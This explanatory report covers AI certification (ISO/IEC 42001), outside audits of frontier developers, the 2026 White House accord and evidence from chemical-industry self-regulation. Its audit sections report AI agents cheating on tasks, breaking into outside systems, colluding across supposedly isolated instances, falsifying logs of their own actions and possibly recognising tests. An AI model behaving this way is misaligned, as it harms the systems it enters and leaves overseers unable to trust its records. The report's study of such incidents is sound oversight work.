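| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish 42001, and companies can seek certification |
| September 2024 | ANAB accredits its first certifier for 42001, the American firm Schellman |
| December 2024 | RvA accredits the British firm BSI |
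| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish 42006 |
| November 2025 | BSI announces that UKAS has accredited it |

Accreditation bodies judged the certifiers that issued certificates before July 2025 by more general requirements. Tesseract Academy accepts that these certificates still have some value. It is a consultancy that sells checks of suppliers' AI certificates, so it has a reason to stress the gaps, but the dates come from public announcements.

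### Reading a certificate

In October 2025, the certifier A-LIGN issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Automation Anywhere, a Californian company whose software automates office work. The certificate expires in October 2028 (A-LIGN, *Certificate of Registration*, 2025).

The certificate's scope includes all the AI-based automation software that Automation Anywhere supplies to customers, including its AI agents. It also covers the models that the company built itself and those it uses from other suppliers, such as OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. For those outside models, the certificate can apply only to how Automation Anywhere selects, uses and monitors them, not to how their developers trained or tested them.

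The certificate lists only one location, the headquarters in San Jose. Development, data science and security are fully included there, while senior management, legal, procurement, customer support and several other functions have "restricted" inclusion, a term the certificate doesn't explain. If engineers in another office work on the same products, a reader can't tell from the certificate whether the auditors looked at those engineers' work.

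The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it, so a reader can't see which of the 38 controls the company excluded. It also carries a disclaimer that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. A customer who reads "ISO 42001 certified" on a supplier's website could easily assume that they are.

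Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate in January 2025, less than four months after Schellman was accredited and six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The first item on its list of key elements is a set of policies and processes to ensure that its AI is ethical, secure and accountable, which is the kind of thing the standard covers. The second, "rigorous testing and monitoring", goes beyond what the standard requires, because the standard makes a company evaluate its performance but lets the company decide how demanding its tests for dangerous abilities should be.

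The announcement doesn't state the certification's scope and refers readers to the certificate in Anthropic's Trust Center. An Anthropic support page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and links to a separate page for users of the consumer versions. A business customer therefore has clearer assurance than someone with a free account, even if both use the same model.

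### Other holders, and how many there are

Several other large companies have announced certificates, with quite different scopes. A certificate for one cloud service doesn't extend to everything else the company builds. AWS's November 2024 certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Salesforce's covers its AI platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI in Slack. Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

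OpenAI claims the broadest scope. Its *Security & privacy* page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and refers to an AI management system "covering OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models", but doesn't name the certifier. It is unclear whether this scope includes experimental models, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products each audit programme covers, has no column for it. These omissions don't show that the badge is wrong, since neither page is presented as a complete list, but a buyer who wants to confirm the certification would have to ask OpenAI for the certificate.

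Nobody seems to have published a reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) breaks down ISO's survey figures for ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, by country and industry, but ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have no public equivalent. The IAF's database, CertSearch, is far larger than any single certifier's list. By May 2024, 1,614 certifiers had uploaded more than 1.35 million certifications of all kinds, according to the IAF (2024). But CertSearch is built for checking particular companies, and Tesseract Academy reports that users can't list the certificates a given certifier has issued.

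### What could refute the claim

A statement about certification can contain several claims, and some are much easier to refute than others.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who could find that |
|---|---|---|
| "We hold a certificate" | The named certifier has no valid certificate for the company | Anyone who knows the certifier |
| "It covers this product" | The product is outside the scope | Anyone with the certificate |
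| "We apply all 38 controls" | An exclusion in the statement of applicability | Buyers to whom the company shows the statement |
| "We run the system as described" | Skipped assessments, or internal audits that exist only on paper | Staff and auditors |
| "Our models are safe" | Dangerous behaviour by a model | Testers of the model, but the certificate doesn't make this claim |

Checking that a certificate exists can take minutes. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company name or certificate number. According to the IAF, CertSearch can alert users when a certificate they are watching expires or the certifier suspends or withdraws it. A company that falsely claimed to be certified would be in much the same legal position as one that falsely claimed to be in Privacy Shield, and the FTC could use the certifier's records as evidence.

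Failing to find a certificate is weaker evidence than finding one. The IAF has required accredited certifiers to upload their certificates since October 2024, with a 12-month transition, but unaccredited certifiers are outside the system. Official registers also have gaps. Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records from the UKAS register in 2026 and found no mention of 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation for the standard. Even when a search succeeds, the listing can lack detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 but gives no scope, certifier or expiry date.

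Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for three things: the certificate number; the names of the certifier and its accreditation body, with the date of accreditation for this standard; and the statement of applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls. This is sensible advice, and a supplier with a valid certificate can easily provide the first two.

A weak system behind a valid certificate is far harder to expose. The audit report normally stays between the company and its certifier, and the next auditor will again see only a sample. Even a serious incident doesn't prove that the system is weak. The standard is written on the assumption that things will go wrong, and it requires the company to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. A company that does this could properly keep its certificate.

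### Fees and refusals

The company chooses its certifier and pays for the audit. A certifier known for refusing certificates risks losing business to a more lenient one, and TRUSTe's skipped reviews show that a paid certifier may not make the checks it claims to make. The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 removes a second source of income from the same client, but the client still pays the audit fee. The final draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover, in proportion to their clients' turnover, for damage caused by a client's non-compliance with the standard. That gives a certifier, or at least its insurer, some reason to care whether clients comply.

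The best evidence of whether certifiers are lenient would be the share of applicants they turn away and the share of certificates they later withdraw. No such figures appear to be public for ISO/IEC 42001. Withdrawals could in principle be counted, since CertSearch records changes of status. Refusals are harder to count, because a company that fails an audit has no reason to announce it and can fix the problems, narrow the scope of the certificate or try another certifier. A low refusal rate would not necessarily mean that certifiers are lenient, because companies usually prepare for months and put off the audit until they expect to pass.

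### Fairly Trained

The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies models rather than the way a company is run. It launched in January 2024 with a label for generative models whose developers had the right to use all their training data. Its founder, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned as an executive at Stability AI because the company argued that training on copyrighted work without permission was "fair use", an exception in US copyright law.

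To qualify, the developer must own the data, have a licence for it or take it from the public domain. A developer that relies on fair use can't get the label. Applicants must also check that their suppliers had the rights they sold, and keep records of what they used to train each model.

This criterion is the same for every applicant, and one unlicensed song in the training data would show that a model didn't meet it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable fact to look for, because each company sets its own limits. However, the evidence for the Fairly Trained label is mainly the developer's written account of its data, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor interviews staff and examines records. A developer that lied to get the label might escape notice until an employee came forward or the model reproduced a recognisable work. The label also covers only the source of the data, so a fairly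 trained model could still be inaccurate or dangerous.

Nine companies had the label at launch, most of them makers of AI music. KL3M, a language model for legal work, received it that March. The big developers of general-purpose chatbots did not have it and could hardly have qualified, since they were arguing in court that their use of copyrighted text was fair use. Many of these developers could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without changing their training data. Buyers learn more about the companies that pass when the criterion is fixed, but such a criterion also excludes the companies that most people buy from.

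### Whether certification changed practice

No published study appears to have tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 changed how companies develop or use AI. Tesseract Academy examined only what a buyer can verify, and the companies' announcements include no before-and-after measurements. Anthropic wrote that its certificate "builds on our existing work", including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had adopted more than a year earlier. Certification may have made that work more orderly or only recorded it.

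Certifiers already hold some of the evidence needed to assess what certification achieves. Their reports list the failures each company had to correct before passing, and a correction made for an auditor is a fairly direct sign of an effect. If certifiers published anonymous totals, such as how many AI developers had no working impact assessment at the first audit but had one a year later, outsiders could begin to measure these effects. Researchers have had much longer to study ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, and can compare how much certified and uncertified factories pollute.

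## Outside audits of frontier developers and the 2026 White House accord

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI work, and can pass the company without testing any of its models. Some frontier developers also let outsiders test their models and check their safety arguments. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The significance of that promise depends on the kind of audit, because people use "audit" to mean at least four different things.

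### Four kinds of audit

| Kind | What the outsider sees | Who pays | Who can edit the report | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test through public access | The product that any customer can use | Usually the tester | The tester | Usually |
| Pre-release test by invitation | An unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards | Taxpayers, if a government institute does it | Depends on a contract that outsiders rarely see | Sometimes, often only as a summary in the company's own report |
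| Review of a company's risk report | The company's argument and some of the private evidence for it | The reviewer, in METR's case | The reviewer, but the company can redact | Yes, in METR's case |
| Full audit against the company's framework | Test logs, records of decisions, staff and models | Not settled | Not settled | No known example |

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google has one safety framework, but the cheating rates of these two models differed almost eightfold. The tracker could refute a claim that a particular model rarely cheats, but it can't show whether Google tested for cheating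 before release or who approved the result.

Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models earlier. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is fairly direct evidence that such testing changes products. The newsletter Superintelligence reported new agreements between the US centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But companies take part voluntarily, and a test of one model reveals little about how the company makes decisions.

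A government tester can also publish unfavourable findings. On 4 August 2026, the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. This made the report awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic.

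### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the third kind of audit, a company argues in writing that its models pose little risk, and an outsider checks whether the evidence supports that argument. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has since reviewed several more of the company's reports.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. One asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months,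 given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but five had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published two versions of its review, one covering the original text and one assuming the correction. No outsider could have found the error from public documents.

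METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. In March, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of the same model sabotaging people's work, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also warned that Anthropic's tests could be less informative if the model recognised it was being tested.

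Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public previously had only Anthropic's own judgement about the threshold. It is therefore significant that an outsider who had seen private evidence publicly doubted that judgement, although this is not a finding that Anthropic broke a promise.

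These reviews are slow compared with the pace of AI development. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, 63 days later. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Preparing for an outside check can also expose problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. They found these transcripts while assembling material for METR at its request, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

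### What METR's investigation found at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

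The investigators made several findings that a tester with only public access could not have made. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

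In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Auditors of every kind rely heavily on such records, so they may now have to consider whether a model has altered its logs, even when the company is honest.

OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its planned remedies. California's suit against the company covers much more. METR also had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

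Still, METR had some influence over its access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. A company has a reason to supply more evidence when an outsider can publicly describe it as incomplete.

### The missing framework audit

A full audit would check whether a company ran every test that its own framework requires, whether it did so on time, and whether the people in charge acted on the results. Brundage and colleagues wrote that no audit of the depth they propose existed in December 2025. No frontier developer appears to have published a completed audit of its framework since then.

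METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer than most outside reviews to checking whether developers keep their promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private evidence about how they control their AI agents. But METR assessed the risk from agents inside the companies, and did not check which promises in its framework each company had kept.

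Such an audit might have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have examined OpenAI's private evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But the auditor could not have settled what the ambiguous framework meant unless OpenAI had written clearer criteria before the audit began.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. In their paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and four co-authors work at AVERI, an institute that studies AI audits.

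| Level | Length | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; its reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Sloppy work; selective reporting; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined |
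| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception by a company with plenty of resources |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, reports that its new model answered 19 of 100 dangerous questions correctly on 2 April, just under the company's limit of 20. An AAL-1 auditor could put similar questions to the model but would largely rely on Larkfield's account of how it ran the original test. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat part of the test, read the original logs and confirm that the model on sale is the one Larkfield tested.

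An AAL-3 auditor would already have been monitoring Larkfield on 2 April, and could search the company's computing records for signs of a stronger model that it had never mentioned. Because Larkfield might have doctored those records, an AAL-4 auditor would inspect the machines themselves.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and thought the two higher levels might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, but the classification is not high praise, since an AAL-1 audit can't detect deliberate concealment.

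The levels would be useful even if nobody adopted the whole scheme. When a company announces that it "passed an independent audit", it could mean three weeks of testing through an API or several years of unrestricted access. If it had to state the level, customers and lawmakers would know which kinds of failure the auditor could have missed.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models reached systems outside their test environments.

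The document is very short, with one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks developers of frontier models to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
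2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

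Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's safety controls work as a whole, which is a clear advantage. But the 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on their models, whereas none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so if it found that the controls were failing, the company could keep to the accord and the public might never find out.

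### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December, after formally adopting its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column of this table covers whether an outsider could tell that a company had missed a date.

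| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company gives details of the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for safety controls | Yes, because an announcement is public |
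| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | No, unless the company reports the meeting |
| No date | Complete an external audit | Nothing to check |

Only the announcement is sure to leave public evidence. The board meeting is the weakest of the five promises. The companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word.

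The requirement to hire an auditor is easy to meet when nobody has specified what the auditor must examine. Larkfield could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a two-week test of one model, to start whenever convenient. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they must set standards for the controls those auditors will assess.

The accord has no penalty, but a company that falsely said it had hired an auditor could face a deception case. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is a vice chair of the task force, so at least one official who worked on the deadlines also has a say in enforcing the law on deception.

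Meeting a deadline would be weak evidence that the accord had changed anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR has begun work inside the company and mentions the accord. But Amodei had promised to bring in outside evaluators earlier in September, and Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for this purpose 11 days before the signing. It would be better evidence if a company that had no outside evaluator in September had a serious one by January.

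### Federal review before release

Separately, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access.

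The terms of this review are not public. In September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release them. The groups argued that a framework for reviewing frontier AI has to be public and that the government should develop it openly.

The government could publish the rules of the review without the tests, some of which it has good reasons to keep secret, since a detailed account of how to elicit help with a weapon could itself be dangerous. Outsiders could then learn which models qualify, what happens when officials find a serious problem, and whether a developer can release the model anyway. At present, customers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that its model "went through federal review", because they don't know what the review involves or whether a model can fail it.

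### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has gone further than either the accord or California's SB 53. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law of this kind.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
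|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The six companies that signed | Large frontier developers |
| Legal force | None | State law |
| First date for an auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Audits required from 2028 |
| How often | Not stated | Every year |

The accord could put auditors to work a year or more before the Illinois requirement does, but a signatory can delay the audit indefinitely or withdraw. The Illinois requirement applies to large developers whether or not they sign the accord. Yearly audits also allow comparisons over time. If an auditor found in 2028 that a company had skipped a tenth of its required tests, the 2029 audit could show whether it was still skipping them.

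A yearly audit alone could still be too slow. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, so an annual auditor would have to decide which version to apply to each model. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with further checks after major releases and serious incidents, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### Independence

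METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000 during the OpenAI investigation. Its funding appears secure, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Companies can also influence METR without paying it, because it needs them to keep inviting it in. In its OpenAI report, METR acknowledges that a harsh investigation might discourage developers from asking outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR says it stands by its conclusions. Its candour is admirable, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed if METR had nothing to lose.

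SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks can't make those supervisors leave.

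The best reply is that METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, found its reasoning inadequate and doubted its judgement about a threshold. The terms have also improved since Gyges wrote. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic have access similar to an employee's, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. These terms answer the worry about censorship but not the one about authority, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

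Accenture's role raises the more familiar problem that the company being examined pays the examiner. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in their trusting the technology. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues would allow a company to pay its own auditor at the lower levels of assurance but not at AAL-3. Economists have used a randomised trial with industrial plants to test how much the source of payment affects auditors' honesty.

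### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

If all six of the accord's signatories wanted teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would together need 36 people who understand frontier models and can be trusted with a company's secrets. Few people outside the companies have both qualifications, and the companies can hire those who do. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about whether the science of evaluation is ready and whether the evaluators are independent.

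In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. The Illinois law should also encourage firms to train auditors, since it guarantees that developers will need them. But auditing could grow faster than the standards for judging auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers issued certificates for a year and a half before a specific standard for judging certifiers existed.

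AI auditing has the same gap. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors and a supervisory body with power to punish bad work, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They recognise that a standard adopted too early could reduce audits to box-ticking. But even a minimal standard could require every report to state who paid for the audit, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and which version of the framework the auditor applied.

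### What the public gets to read

An auditor with deep access will see things that a company has good reason to keep secret, such as training methods that a rival could copy. The terms METR worked under in 2026 show how companies have tried to handle this:

| METR's work | The company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's research-automation argument, May | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
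| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Could redact non-public information | Some redactions, with the important ones noted in the text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review contained little that the company needed to hide. METR had seen far more when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it had removed information from that assessment that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to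 publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take many of them on trust.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a reasonable compromise because readers who can't check the reasoning still know where it relies on hidden evidence, which a company doesn't have to reveal in its own risk report.

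Companies are also right to worry about leaks. Every outsider with deep access is another possible target, and an auditor who works for several developers would hold secrets from all of them. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publishing a shorter version. The accord provides for reporting to the board but not to a regulator or the public. A board committee can order changes that METR can only recommend, but its members owe their duties to the company, and they may be the only people outside management who learn that an audit went badly.

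## Evidence from chemical plants and factories

Too few companies have signed AI pledges, and too recently, for anyone to reliably estimate whether signing changed their conduct. Chemical companies and factories have made similar promises since the 1980s. Governments recorded pollution and violations at thousands of plants, some that joined these schemes and some that didn't, so researchers could compare the two groups.

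The main difficulty is self-selection. Companies choose whether to join, and the resulting bias can go either way. A useless scheme will appear to work if clean companies join because it takes them little effort, while a useful one may appear to do harm if it attracts dirty companies that want to improve their image.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who has studied such industry codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

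The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, much as an AI developer does in its safety framework. It also graded its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The section on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

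*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. This comparison was possible because, since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. The data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

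They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a positive score, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. They counted a company as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

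Members were dirtier than non-members of the same size in the same line of business, and they tended to work in dirtier lines of business. After adjusting for these differences, King and Lenox found that members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8 points.

That result depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted data show almost no relation between membership and improvement. Dirty companies tend to improve faster than clean ones, partly because they have easy improvements left to make and partly because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. Members started out dirtier, so they should have improved faster, but they didn't. King and Lenox also tried a stricter method, which in effect compares companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, and found no significant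 difference in either direction. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

A comparison with the years before the code gives a similar result. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported large reductions since adopting the code. Without figures for non-members, such reports would have looked like evidence that the code worked.

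### Why weak performers join

King and Lenox suggest several reasons why a dirty company might want to belong. It has the most to learn from better-run members. It is also more likely to face campaigns, lawsuits and inspections, and membership offers some protection because the company can argue after an accident that it was following accepted practice. If outsiders can't measure pollution for themselves, a common code also makes good and bad companies look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Once the pressure eases, a member may put less effort into cleaning up.

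Not every member made this calculation. Many of the companies on the list in 1990 had probably joined the association for its lobbying and had to accept the code when the association introduced it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew about the code. They were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look worse than they were. The study measured only toxic emissions, although Responsible Care also covered accidents, transport and workers' safety.

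The findings seem to have had some influence. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. However, the original study's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether outside checks made members cleaner.

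AI pledges, by contrast, may well attract the more careful developers, as the earliest White House commitments may have done. But a careless developer has the same reasons to sign as a dirty chemical company, so a signature alone is poor evidence of whether a developer is careful.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified site doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules than before. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site in the standard's early years.

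In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined whether certified sites were better at obeying US air pollution law. Of the 3,709 sites in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each site as out of compliance.

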